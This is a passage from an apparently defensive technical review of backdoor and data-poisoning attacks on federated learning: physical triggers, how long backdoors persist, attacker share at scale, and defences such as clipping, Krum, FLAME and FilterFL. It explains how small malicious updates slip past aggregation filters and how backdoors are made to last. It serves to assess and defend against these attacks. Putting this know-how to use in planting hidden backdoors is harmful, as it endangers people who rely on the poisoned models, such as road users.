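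Subtracting the second equation from the first gives D · (x − x′) = c, so the size of D is at least |c| / |x − x′|. The attacker therefore needs a large change if the network represents the two inputs almost identically. Moving the representations ten times further apart makes the minimum ten times smaller, and a smaller change is easier to hide from a server that limits the size of updates.

Wang and colleagues report that edge-case attacks worked when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious, and that even plain data poisoning could succeed. This qualifies the earlier finding that averaging defeats data poisoning, and they attribute the earlier failures to attackers training on too few rare examples. The malicious share in their attacks is still five to ten times that in the fleet.

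They also found that larger networks were easier to backdoor, presumably because they have spare capacity to learn an extra rule. Shrinking the network made the attack harder but also lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs, so few operators would choose it as a defence.

### Honest clients that have seen the same object

Honest clients weaken the backdoor when they train on correctly labelled pictures of the trigger object, as with the sunglasses and the stop sign above. A backdoor triggered by a digital pattern that exists only in the attacker's files is not weakened this way.

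A simple calculation shows how much honest pictures matter. Suppose that m poisoned examples show the trigger with the target label, that h honest examples show it with the correct label, and that nothing else in the images separates the two groups. If the model gives the target label a probability of q and the correct label the rest, the usual loss on these examples is

−m · ln q − h · ln(1 − q)

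The training loss is smallest when the model assigns the target label a probability of q = m / (m + h), where m is the number of poisoned examples and h is the number of honest ones. The model therefore predicts the target label only if the poisoned examples outnumber the honest ones.

In the fleet, with 1,000 images per vehicle, the attacker has 30,000 poisoned images. Honest vehicles would have as many correct examples if the trigger appeared in 0.03% of their images. The umbrella arrangement in *CIS-BA* appears in about 1.5% of COCO's training photographs. If the fleet's images were similar, correct examples would outnumber poisoned ones by about 50 to 1. In a federation of eight clients with two malicious, poisoned examples would outnumber correct ones by almost 7 to 1. The umbrella is therefore a poor trigger in a large fleet, though it could be a good one in a small federation.

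The calculation assumes that the attacker can only poison data, and it ignores the order of training. A real network may learn some detail that separates the attacker's images from honest clients' images, as Wenger and colleagues' face recognition models did with ordinary glasses. The backdoor would then survive, but only for inputs that share the detail.

Wang and colleagues tested how correctly labelled examples from honest clients affect the attack. They gave the attacker all, half or a tenth of the rare inputs and gave honest clients the rest. In all five tasks, the attack weakened as the honest clients' share grew, though it was still fairly strong when each side held half. Of the experiments described here, this one is the closest to the physical problem, but it used existing photographs and texts, not objects placed in front of clients' cameras.

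Many experiments remove this effect by keeping images with the trigger out of honest clients' data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues arranged the data so that only the attacker had images of cars with the trigger. They report that the attack also works when honest clients hold similar images, but that the model forgets the backdoor faster. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) reuses the striped-wall trigger and also excludes such images from the clients' training data. This is a fair test for a trigger that only the attacker has, but it overstates the danger of triggers such as sunglasses or a common sticker, so a reviewer should ask what images the honest clients held.

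A physical trigger can also add correctly labeled examples of itself to the training data, because passing vehicles may record a stop sign with the sticker on it and people will still label it "stop". If the current model supplies the labels instead and already misclassifies the sign, it would give the new images the attacker's label, and training on them would strengthen the backdoor. An operator that labels data automatically should therefore use a model that the federation did not train.

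An attacker can also poison the shared model through honest clients. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020) studied home gateways that jointly learn to recognise abnormal network traffic. The gateways are the clients, and the attacker controls only household devices connected to them. While a gateway is learning, the compromised devices add small amounts of attack traffic to their normal traffic. The gateway trains on this mixture with unmodified software, and the shared model learns to let the attack traffic through.

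The trigger in that study is network traffic, not something a camera or microphone records, but the route matters for sensors too. Many clients could be training on poisoned data even though a count of compromised clients would be zero. The route is easier with traffic than with road signs because the gateway treats whatever it records during learning as normal, so the attacker needs no false labels.

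### The colour of a mask

How easily a backdoor enters the shared model may depend on what the trigger object looks like, even when the type of object, the clients and the amount of poisoned data stay the same. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) tested this in *Color Matters* with black and white face masks and sunglasses, using a model that classifies people's hair colour. The attacker wanted the model to label black hair as blond in some tests and blond hair as black in others.

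Two of ten simulated clients were malicious. Each client held 1,000 photographs, and the malicious ones added the trigger to 300 of theirs, so 6% of all photographs were poisoned. The researchers used an image-editing model to add the masks and sunglasses to the faces, so the results are evidence about edited images. They first ran the attack without a defence. They then ran a stronger attack, from their earlier paper *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), against Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates. The table gives attack success rates with standard deviations.

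| Trigger and target label | Black, no defence | White, no defence | Black, stronger attack with Multi-Krum | White, stronger attack with Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, "blond" | 84.7 ± 11.1% | 91.7 ± 2.1% | 71.8 ± 35.5% | 86.1 ± 11.1% |
| Mask, "black" | 99.9 ± 0.3% | 91.3 ± 4.2% | 99.8 ± 0.4% | 95.5 ± 0.8% |
| Sunglasses, "blond" | 87.9 ± 4.4% | 94.1 ± 2.3% | 90.1 ± 2.6% | 96.9 ± 2.2% |
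| Sunglasses, "black" | 96.6 ± 1.4% | 93.0 ± 1.1% | 97.7 ± 1.2% | 94.9 ± 1.2% |

In all eight comparisons, the trigger colour closer to the target hair colour worked better. Herath and colleagues put the advantage at about 3 to 7 points, but the differences in their results range from 2.8 to 14.3. The largest difference is the least reliable. The black mask's mean of 71.8% has a standard deviation of 35.5 points, so the attack must have done very badly in at least one run, and clean accuracy was also unstable there, at 78.7 ± 12.6%. The sunglasses results are better evidence because most of their differences are larger than the standard deviations. Herath and colleagues do not say how many runs each mean covers.

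A white mask might also make a model trained without the backdoor more likely to predict "blond", because the mask puts more light pixels near the hair. Running such a model on the same edited photographs would have separated this effect from the backdoor's. The table also cannot show how well Multi-Krum works, because the attack changed along with the defence.

A defender who tests only black sunglasses may underestimate the risk from white ones by several points, and a single run per colour could give a result anywhere in the black mask's range.

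### After the attackers stop

A malicious client may take part for a few rounds and never return. Honest training then continues without it, and the backdoor often fades. The averaging formula gives a rough idea of how fast. Let b run from 0, for a clean model, to 1, for the model the attacker wants. Suppose that malicious clients supply a share s of every average and always return a fully backdoored model, and that honest training removes a share r of the backdoor it receives. Then

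b′ = s + (1 − s)(1 − r) · b

and b levels off at s / (s + r − s·r).

With one malicious vehicle in 1,000 and honest training that removes 1% of the backdoor per round, the backdoor levels off at 9% of full strength. If honest training removes only 0.01% per round, because hardly any honest data resemble the trigger, it reaches 91%. With two malicious clients in eight, it reaches 97% even at the 1% rate. Once the attackers stop, the backdoor loses half its strength in about 69 rounds at the 1% rate and about 6,900 at the 0.01% rate. A rare trigger therefore lets a weak attacker's small contributions build up and makes the backdoor last longer after the attack stops.

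Real networks do not behave this smoothly. In the car experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the success rate dropped soon after the malicious round and then rose again. A defender who tests only one version, during the dip, could wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone. In their text task, backdoors planted very early disappeared quickly, while those planted after the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds tended to last, because later honest updates are smaller and partly cancel each other out.

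Attackers can also try to make a backdoor last longer. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) placed the backdoor in parameters that training changes little, so later updates from honest clients disturb it less. Across ten image and language tasks, they found that this could double how long existing backdoors lasted.

Later attacks reportedly survive longer, but under conditions that favor the attacker. According to Lian and colleagues, FCBA still succeeded 99.5% of the time on handwritten digits, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on German road signs after 120 rounds of honest training, but it needs 14 malicious clients. SATA had a success rate of 86.7% after 100 rounds, but that is the best of three runs. All these triggers are digital. Of the 19 studies of coordinated backdoors that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 never measured what happens once only honest clients remain, and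 a high success rate during poisoning is weak evidence that a backdoor will persist.

One set of experiments suggests that the number of malicious updates matters more than the number of attackers. In one test, malicious clients sent enlarged updates in a few early rounds and then stopped. After 100 rounds without malicious updates, a backdoor planted by four clients had a success rate 22.8 percentage points higher than one planted by a single client that attacked once. When a single client attacked four times, its success rate was within 6.1 points of the four clients' rate. A server that limits how often each client can take part therefore also limits how strong a backdoor one client can plant.

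Google's "Hey Google" training ran 2,000 rounds in about a week. At that pace, 120 rounds take roughly ten hours. An operator that releases a new model every month needs to know whether a backdoor lasts for weeks of training, and experiments of 100 or 120 rounds are too short to show this.

The attack's success can depend as much on which version of the model is chosen as on the trigger. In one variant of the aircraft-engine study, each operator kept the last layers of its model private and shared only the earlier ones. In each of five runs, the researchers selected the version from the round with the best predictions. The attack succeeded against honest operators 14% of the time in a version from round 11 and 100% of the time in one from round 45. The average was 63.3 ± 32.0%, about the same as for the malicious operator's own model, so the private layers gave no protection.

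An assessor should therefore test the version that the operator will release, since results from a neighbouring round may not apply. When a backdoor fades from the shared model, only devices that keep updating lose it. A camera that downloads a backdoored model and never replaces it keeps the backdoor.

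## Attack results under realistic participation

Many of the backdoors described so far relied on conditions that are unlikely in a deployed federation. The attacker controlled a tenth or a quarter of the clients, or the server selected a malicious client in exactly the round that suited the attack. Shejwalkar et al. and Chen et al. tested poisoning under conditions closer to deployment, and both conclude that earlier research overstates the danger, although only Chen et al. measured backdoors.

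### Overall accuracy at production scale

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated large federations that trained models to recognise handwritten characters (FEMNIST), classify small photographs (CIFAR-10) or classify shopping records (Purchase). The server drew 25 or 50 clients per round and simply averaged their updates. The attacker wanted to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. The table shows accuracy with and without the attack.

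| Task | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The loss of 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 came from a single malicious client, which the server would select in about 25 of the 1,000 rounds. That client held 50,000 poisoned examples, as many as the whole training set and ten times what the researchers consider practical. With practical amounts, they report negligible damage from data poisoning.

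The model poisoning figures are less reliable. Since 0.01% of 1,000 clients is 0.1 of a client, the CIFAR-10 figure cannot describe a fixed group of whole clients, and neither can the Purchase figure. For FEMNIST, the paper's introduction gives losses of 2 points for data poisoning and 10 for model poisoning, but a later passage gives about 5 and 2. All the accuracies are the model's best from any round, so they would not reveal an attack that ruined only the last rounds.

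Even if every figure were exact, the experiment could not show whether the model contained a backdoor. If one road sign in 10,000 carries the attacker's sticker and the attack succeeds every time, accuracy over all signs falls by only 0.01 percentage points. No operator would notice a drop that small, so the federation could still pass the test.

In an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues write that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor even against state-of-the-art defences, although the same method has no effect on overall accuracy in an undefended federation. Anyone who cites their paper as evidence that production systems resist backdoors therefore contradicts it.

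### Backdoors with uneven clients

Chen and colleagues compared six backdoor attacks in an "ideal" and a "practical" setting. Both had 100 simulated clients, between 1% and 10% of them malicious, and the server drew ten clients per round. In the ideal setting, clients held similar data, had equally fast devices and never lost their connection. In the practical setting, the mix of labels differed between clients, slower devices trained less, and some updates failed to arrive. The server averaged the updates and used no defence.

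The researchers object to the common habit of reporting only the success rate in the last round, since that rate can swing widely from one round to the next. They average it over the last tenth of training instead, which is 200 rounds for images and 50 for text and tables. If aₜ is the attack success rate after round t, and the last tenth contains K rounds, their two measures are

mean = (1/K) Σ aₜ

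spread = √[(1/K) Σ (aₜ − mean)²]

The paper summarizes the attack's success rate over a stretch of rounds with a mean and what it calls a variance, though the square root in the formula makes it a standard deviation. An attack that alternates between 95% and 15% has a mean of 55% and a standard deviation of 40 points, but a paper that reports only the last round could give 95%. The paper also calculates both measures for clean accuracy, because a backdoor that visibly damages the model is easy to catch. An operator releases one version of the model, not an average, so a reviewer should also ask for the highest success rate in that stretch.

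In the ideal setting, several attacks came close to complete success on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, results depended heavily on the data:

- On hospital records (Texas100), the edge-case attack, which targets rare inputs, stayed strong at every malicious share. Model replacement, Neurotoxin and the attack that splits a trigger among several clients all stayed much weaker.
- On shopping records (Purchase100), the split trigger did well at one malicious share and worse at others, and where it did well, clean accuracy collapsed. Model replacement was largely ineffective.
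- On CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, several attacks still had high success rates. On CIFAR-10, the rates often varied widely between rounds.

More malicious clients did not always produce a stronger backdoor, so a single result with 5% or 10% malicious clients may not be an upper limit for smaller shares.

It is less clear why the attacks weakened. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to random client selection, but they define the two settings only by differences in data, devices and connections. To measure the effect of random selection, they would have had to compare it with a fixed schedule while keeping everything else the same. Their practical threat model also excludes enlarged updates because, they argue, enlargement damages accuracy too visibly. Model replacement depends on enlargement, so its poor results may be due to this exclusion rather than to differences between clients.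 The paper does not specify the scaling, the trigger patterns or the share of each malicious client's data that was false.

The practical setting still favors the attacker in one respect, because a single malicious client supplies about a tenth of the update in any round it joins. That is a hundred times the share of one vehicle in the invented fleet. All the triggers were digital and the clients were simulated, so the results cannot show how often a real object would activate the surviving backdoors.

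### Attackers whom the server selects separately

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for backdoors in federated learning, reports results for clients selected at random. In these tests, 10% of the clients were malicious, and the attack ran for 300 rounds on a model that had already finished ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 tests used 100 clients, with ten per round, and the FEMNIST tests used 3,550, with 30 per round. The table gives the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack when client updates were combined by plain averaging. The number in brackets is how many rounds the rate stayed above 50% after the attack stopped, out of 300 further rounds.

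| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% (263) | 65.2% (48) |
| Pattern split among clients | 37.8% (0) | 0.2% (0) |
| Edge-case inputs | 46.6% (0) | 91.6% (198) |
| Optimised pattern (A3FL) | 96.9% (299) | 60.1% (40) |
| Optimised pattern (IBA) | 100.0% (299) | 97.6% (299) |

The split pattern did worst on both datasets. The paper that introduced it had the server select all the attackers together, and Dao and colleagues found that the attack became stronger and lasted longer when they restored this condition. An attacker selected alone trains the model on only one piece of the trigger, and updates from honest clients can weaken its effect before the next piece arrives.

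The two optimised patterns look much more dangerous partly because they can succeed without a backdoor. The attacker repeatedly adjusts them to the current model. On CIFAR-10, such patterns succeeded up to 60% of the time before any malicious client had poisoned anything, so at that stage they were adversarial examples.

Dao and colleagues also found mistakes in the code behind earlier results. Most attacks added the trigger after the software had rescaled the image for the model. The A3FL code allowed pixel values that no real image could contain, and the attack became significantly weaker once they corrected this. The Neurotoxin code trained and tested the backdoor on the same data. The first two mistakes matter especially for physical triggers, because a person with a sticker cannot change the image after it is rescaled, and a camera cannot record a colour outside its range.

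The fixed pattern and the edge-case inputs are closer to a physical trigger than the optimised patterns are, because a sticker does not change from round to round. Their results range from 46.6% to 91.6% when the attacker controls a tenth of all clients.

### The dispute over scale

One reason to doubt that backdoors threaten large federations is the number of clients an attacker would need. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) simulated 3,383 people who each contributed handwritten digits. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones. The attack was much less effective when 0.33% of clients were malicious than when 3.3% were, and the researchers conclude that it degrades below 1%. In a federation of ten million phones, which they consider a realistic size, 1% would be 100,000 phones.

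*Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the stronger attacks, which plants backdoors in parts of the network that ordinary training hardly changes. In a test with handwritten characters, the attack succeeded almost completely with 1% of clients when the server had no defence, but needed 10% when the server used clipping. Shi, Ji and colleagues write that their method may not perform well with millions of participants and that no existing method can genuinely compromise training at that scale.

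With a single malicious client among 100, Shi and colleagues found that attack success rose as the server went from selecting 10 clients per round to selecting 50, because the malicious client took part more often. Success then fell between 50 and 70, as that client's share of each average shrank. An attacker in a large federation faces both disadvantages, because the server rarely selects any particular phone and gives it little weight when it does. *Beyond Corner Patches*, which proposes an attack, likewise lists random selection and an unknown aggregation rule among the reasons backdoors are harder to plant in a federation than in a centrally trained model.

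The opposing argument is that a backdoor needs far less influence than an attack on overall accuracy. Honest clients all counteract an attack on overall accuracy in every round because they train on the inputs it affects, but only clients with similar data counteract a backdoor that targets one rare input, and there may be no such clients. *CARVY-FL* (2026), a paper on defending federations by voting, treats backdoors combined with model replacement as its main threat because a few clients can cause a high rate of targeted errors while ordinary accuracy stays high.

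The text experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only eight malicious clients out of 83,293. That is about 0.01%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for model poisoning. The server drew 100 clients per round, so it would select one of the eight about once in a 100-round experiment. A single enlarged update was enough to plant the backdoor, so infrequent selection offered little protection. Data poisoning needed 400 clients by the lower of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' two figures. That is about 0.5%, five times the practical limit for that type of attack.

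Having many clients does not protect the model if the attacker's share stays the same. Dao and colleagues used model replacement on two text tasks, with 83,293 and 660,120 simulated clients, and the attack's success rate stayed above 95% even 200 rounds after the attack ended. Accuracy on ordinary text hardly fell, which weakens the claim by Chen and colleagues that enlarged updates are always conspicuous. But an attacker with a tenth of the clients in the larger task would control about 66,000 of them, so the result does not show whether an attacker with eight could succeed.

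An attacker may also be satisfied with a success rate that would count as a failure in a research paper. If 1,000 vehicles a day pass a stop sign with a sticker on it and the backdoor works 10% of the time, about 100 a day will misread the sign. The same backdoor would be nearly useless to an attacker who needs a particular car to fail at a particular moment.

Sun and colleagues and Bagdasaryan and colleagues both let the attacker enlarge updates, but the share of clients the attacker had to control differed by a factor of about 100 between the two studies. The breadth of the backdoor probably explains much of the difference. Sun and colleagues tried to make the model misclassify about 300 images by 30 people, while honest clients could hold the same images with correct labels. The attack became harder as they increased the number of people from 10 to 50. Bagdasaryan and colleagues only needed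 the model to predict one chosen word after one chosen sentence, which hardly any honest client would have typed.

Physical triggers fall between these cases. A single sticker is a narrow target, but a model must recognise it at many distances and angles, and every honest vehicle that passes it may add a correctly labelled image. The evidence favours the sceptics for a large fleet whose server limits the size of updates, particularly if the trigger is a common object. Their case is much weaker for a rare trigger and a server that accepts updates of any size. No experiment on either side used a physical trigger with as few as 0.1% of clients malicious, so the dispute is unresolved for the systems that concern an assessor here.

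### Federations of a few organisations

Scale offers no protection to a federation of ten hospitals, where an attacker inside one of them never has to wait for selection.

Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless consider model poisoning impractical in such federations. An outsider would have to break into a bank or hospital, change its training software and stay undetected throughout training. Most large data breaches, by contrast, are short thefts that leave the victim's systems unchanged. A member that deliberately poisoned the model would break its contract and might commit a crime, and the other members would know whom to sue. These are good reasons to expect few attempts, but they concern incentives, which the researchers did not measure. A disgruntled engineer with access to the training software faces fewer of these obstacles than an outsider.

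The researchers did test data poisoning in a simulated federation of 50 organisations. Each organisation collected data from its own customers or patients, and the attacker controlled a small share of those people, spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations. Neither arrangement lowered the model's accuracy. This result is weak evidence about backdoors, because a few hundred false examples of one rare object might be enough to plant one. The researchers note that organisations can inspect their data and remove wrong labels. They leave clean-label attacks, which would survive such an inspection, to later work.

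Experiments with backdoors are less reassuring. Shi and colleagues simulated two federated systems, one for detecting eye disease and one for face recognition, each with ten clients, one of them malicious. Ten rounds after the attack, the models still gave the target label to more than 88% of the chosen images. In the round of the attack, the eye model lost only about 2.6 points of accuracy, but the face model lost about 21, because each person's photographs were all on one client and the malicious client had no photographs of most people. An operator who checked accuracy after every round would have caught the attack on the face model but probably missed the one on the eye model.

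The triggers were 100 existing images of the same class, with nothing added. The success rate therefore measures how often the model mislabelled those images, not whether it would mislabel a new photograph of an object.

Shi and colleagues also ran their attack on four open-source platforms for federated learning, using a public dataset on loans. It succeeded more than 93% of the time on each. On two of the platforms, the server directs the client's training step by step, but this did not stop the attack, because whoever controls the client's computer can replace the finished model before it is sent. The attack added less than 30 seconds to the client's work, well within the two minutes that servers typically wait. These tests are stronger evidence than a simulation written for one paper, because they show that ordinary platform software accepts the malicious update. However, they were run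 in a laboratory without live data, staff or a release process, and loan records cannot contain a physical trigger.

The members' contracts are therefore most useful if they address the remaining attack routes by specifying who may change the training software, who labels the data, and whether the operator may exclude a member while it investigates.

### Correcting a published success rate

A reviewer applying a published result to a particular system should start with the trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned model. If a paper reports 100% and that model gives the target label to 60% of the triggered inputs, poisoning accounts for 40 percentage points. The reviewer should then replace the success rate from the last round with the rates from the final tenth of training, if the paper provides them.

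The results also need correcting for participation, where the usual percentages can mislead. The table compares the CIFAR-10 experiment by Dao and colleagues with the invented fleet, assuming that 30% of each malicious vehicle's data is false.

| | CIFAR-10 experiment | Invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100 | 100,000 |
| Malicious clients | 10 | 100 |
| Clients drawn per round | 10 | 1,000 |
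| Malicious clients per round, on average | 1 | 1 |
| Rounds with at least one malicious client | 67% | 63% |
| Average malicious share of the update | 10% | 0.1% |
| Poisoning rate | About 3% | 0.03% |

The server selects malicious clients almost equally often in both federations, but in the fleet they have a hundredth of the weight they have in the other federation. Correcting only for selection frequency would leave the published 58.2% for a fixed pattern nearly unchanged, and the resulting estimate would be badly wrong.

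How much the lower weight matters depends on how quickly honest training removes the backdoor. In the simple averaging model from the previous section, if honest training removes 1% of the backdoor per round, the backdoor would be at 92% of full strength after 300 rounds in the small federation and 9% in the fleet. If honest training removes only 0.01% per round, the figures are almost 100% and 26%, and the fleet's figure would keep rising if the attack continued. Strength does not translate directly into success rate, since a half-strength backdoor may work nearly always or hardly ever. But the figures do show that no single correction for the lower weight applies to every trigger, so a reviewer needs to know how quickly the backdoor faded after the attack stopped.

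The server's learning rate, which sets how far the global model moves towards the clients' average in each round, also affects attack results. In experiments by Dao and colleagues, a higher rate planted the backdoor faster but erased it faster once the attack ended. An experiment that uses a different rate from the operator's can therefore give misleading estimates of both speeds.

Attack results need a separate correction for the type of trigger, which cannot be calculated by multiplying percentages. On a fully backdoored detector, the printed shirt described earlier had a success rate about 20 percentage points lower than its edited version. The drop could be much larger on a model with a diluted backdoor, because a weak backdoor may respond only to a clear, frontal view of the trigger.

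A corrected number is therefore best used to decide which experiment to run. The reviewer can ask for a repeat with the deployment's malicious share and number of clients per round, using photographs of the real object. If simulating 1,000 clients per round takes too much compute, a smaller simulation can give the malicious update the weight it would have in the deployment, but with fewer honest updates, their average will vary more from round to round.

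## Filtering client updates at the server

Most of the attacks in the previous section targeted servers that simply averaged the updates. A server can instead shrink, discard or reweight suspicious updates before combining them. It receives only parameter changes, not images of the sticker or the sunglasses, so a physical trigger affects this filtering only through the update it produces.

Physical triggers could be easier to filter than digital ones because a real object looks different from every angle and distance, so the attacker may need to change the model more to make it respond reliably. But they could be harder to filter because honest clients also photograph objects used as triggers, such as sunglasses, and their updates change some of the same parameters. None of the studies below measured which effect is stronger.

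To see how the rules differ, suppose five clients each send an update to two parameters. Raising the first improves ordinary recognition, and raising the second strengthens the backdoor. One client is malicious and sends either a large update or a small one.

| Client | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B, honest | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| C, honest | 1.1 | 0.0 |
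| D, honest, with correctly labelled photographs of the trigger object | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Malicious, large update | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Malicious, small update | 1.0 | 0.3 |

With plain averaging, the large update raises the second parameter by 0.64. With the small update, the parameter falls by 0.10 because D's correction outweighs the attack.

### Clipping and noise

Norm bounding, or clipping, limits the length of each update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If n clients send updates uₖ and the limit is B, the next global model is

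w′ = w + (1/n) Σₖ uₖ · min(1, B / ‖uₖ‖)

In the example, the large update has a length of 4.12. With a limit of 1.2, the server multiplies it by 0.29, and the second parameter rises by 0.07 instead of 0.64. The small update has a length of 1.04, so the server leaves it unchanged.

The early evidence for clipping comes from the handwriting experiment by Sun and colleagues. In their tests of different limits on update length, the server drew 30 clients per round, one of them malicious, and the attacker knew the limit and stayed within it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. Because the server averages 30 updates, one client could move the model by at most 0.1 per round under the lower limit and 0.17 under the higher one, so an operator would have had little room for error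 in choosing between them.

With the limit at 5, Sun and colleagues also added a small random number to every parameter, which weakened the backdoor further with little loss of accuracy. The paper calls the noise level of 0.025 the variance in the text but the standard deviation in a chart. The two readings differ by a factor of about six, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the published code.

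Noise works better against a brief attack than a long one. Suppose an attacker raises a parameter by 0.01 in every round and the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.025. After one round, the noise hides the change. After 100 rounds, the attacker's changes add up to 1.0, while the noise typically adds up to only about 0.25 because its positive and negative values partly cancel. Training by honest clients would reduce both totals.

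Other studies found these defences less effective on different tasks. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), backdoors in three Reddit text tasks still succeeded about 60% to 70% of the time with clipping. On a dataset of short messages labelled by sentiment, the rate was 43% with clipping and 35% with clipping and noise. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that clipping and noise strong enough to stop their backdoor also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) reports that the defences it tested weakened backdoors aimed at particular inputs, but none removed them completely.

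Clipping is still worth using because it prevents model replacement with almost no loss of accuracy. In a test by Shejwalkar and colleagues with 1,000 clients and CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy was 86.6% with or without clipping.

### Trimmed mean and Krum

Trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the clients' values, removes a fixed number from each end and averages the rest. If it removes one value from each end for the second parameter in the example, it discards D's −0.8 and the malicious client's value, whether that is 4.0 or 0.3, and the parameter does not change. The four honest clients alone would have lowered it by 0.2. The malicious client therefore affects the result even though the server discards its value, because the server also discards D's.

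With trimmed mean, whoever runs the server has to guess how many values to remove. Mitra and colleagues removed the highest and the lowest value in their federation of four aircraft operators. In a test separate from the backdoor one, two of the operators took part in a coordinated attack, and trimmed mean failed as completely as plain averaging.

Krum, which survived that attack, compares whole updates. If the server expects at most f malicious clients out of n, it gives client k the score

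sₖ = Σⱼ ‖uₖ − uⱼ‖²

where the sum covers the n − f − 2 updates closest to uₖ. The server uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the others. With f = 1 in the example, each score covers two neighbours. If the malicious client sends the small update, the scores are 0.06 for A, 0.07 for C, 0.10 for B, 0.14 for the malicious client and 1.87 for D. Krum selects A.

Multi-Krum averages several updates instead of using one. If the server averages the four updates with the lowest scores, it keeps the malicious update and discards D's. The second parameter then rises by 0.075, whereas plain averaging would have lowered it by 0.10. If the attacker had sent the large update, its score would have been about 31, and the server would have discarded it.

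Krum's guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 clients. To average c updates with Multi-Krum, Shejwalkar and colleagues require n − c > 2f + 2. Five clients are too few to meet this condition, so the example only illustrates the scoring. A group of ten hospitals that wants protection against two malicious members could average only three of its ten updates per round.

Filtering rules look for updates that differ from the rest, so a small malicious update can get through. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the deviation δ as the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. Filtering works when δ is large. When δ is small, the server can remove the backdoor by training the combined model further on a small clean dataset. If the server uses only one of these defences, an attacker can choose a δ that the defence does not cover.

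The researchers used this idea to defeat 13 defences in federations of 20 clients, needing between one and four malicious clients. Their attacker knew the aggregation rule, its settings and all the honest updates in advance, which is more than a real attacker is likely to know. Three combinations of filtering and further training withstood every test, including one that used Krum. The further training needed up to 2,000 clean images, fewer than the 2,400 that the average client held. An operator without access to representative data could not use this method.

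Good results with Krum may not hold against an attacker who adapts to it. Mitra and colleagues cite an attack that poisons only a few layers of the network and succeeds up to 97% of the time while evading Multi-Krum, trimmed mean and FLAME. They expect their own Krum defence would probably fail against it.

### Direction, trust and generated triggers

FLAME combines three defences. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, first compare the directions of updates using the cosine distance

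1 − (uⱼ · uₖ) / (‖uⱼ‖ ‖uₖ‖)

which does not change when an attacker enlarges an update. The server groups updates that point in similar directions and keeps only a group that contains more than half of the clients. It then clips these updates to the median length of all the updates it received. Finally, it averages them and adds noise in proportion to that median.

In the example, the small malicious update points 17 degrees to one side of C's update, and D's points 63 degrees to the other side. FLAME would probably keep the malicious update and discard D's. Clipping would shorten the malicious update by only about 4%, so removing the backdoor would depend mostly on the noise. Nguyen and colleagues prove that enough noise removes a backdoor from a linear model, but they rely on experiments for neural networks.

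In FLTrust, as Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Decoding FL Defenses*, the server computes a reference update u₀ on a small dataset it trusts. Client k's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update uₖ and u₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales all client updates to the length of u₀ and averages them, weighted by trust score.

If u₀ is (1.0, 0.0) in the example, the large malicious update gets a trust score of 0.24 and the small one gets 0.96. D gets 0.45, less than half the small malicious update's score, because the trusted dataset contains nothing like D's photographs. The operator can reduce this problem by collecting trusted data from a wider range of places.

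FilterFL tries to reconstruct the trigger from the models. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023) described an early version in *Protect Federated Learning Against Backdoor Attacks via Data-Free Trigger Generation*. The method has three stages:

1. For each class, the server trains an image generator to produce an image that the new global model assigns to that class and the previous global model cannot classify clearly. The image represents something the model has just learned.
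2. The server trains a second generator to find the part of this new knowledge that changes the predicted class of other images when added to them. Ordinary features rarely do this as strongly as a trigger does.
3. The server shows the resulting images to each client's model, excludes any model that assigns one to its class with high confidence, and averages the rest.

With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the server would exclude a client whose model gives a suspected trigger a 97% probability of being a speed limit sign and keep clients whose models give it 20%.

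FilterFL needs no images from clients, but it assumes that the previous global model is clean. This could be a problem in the invented fleet, where a backdoor might build up over hundreds of rounds, changing little from one global model to the next. The method may also work better for fixed digital patterns than for real objects, since adding the same image to every scene does not reproduce how a hat or a pair of sunglasses looks from different angles.

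Yang and colleagues compared these rules on CIFAR-10 with a digital trigger. Ten of 100 simulated clients were malicious, and the server drew ten clients per round. Lower values of the parameter α spread the classes less evenly across clients. The table gives attack success rates, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Rule | Similar clients | Uneven clients (α = 0.5) | Very uneven clients (α = 0.1) |
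|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 91.7% (84%) | 92.8% (85%) | 97.0% (77%) |
| Trimmed mean | 14.3% (86%) | 64.5% (85%) | 97.1% (67%) |
| Krum | 2.8% (85%) | 7.2% (71%) | 3.7% (39%) |
| Multi-Krum | 21.6% (86%) | 78.1% (84%) | 97.9% (68%) |
| FLAME | 10.9% (86%) | 93.8% (82%) | 98.9% (67%) |
| FilterFL | 2.3% (87%) | 2.5% (85%) | 7.4% (73%) |

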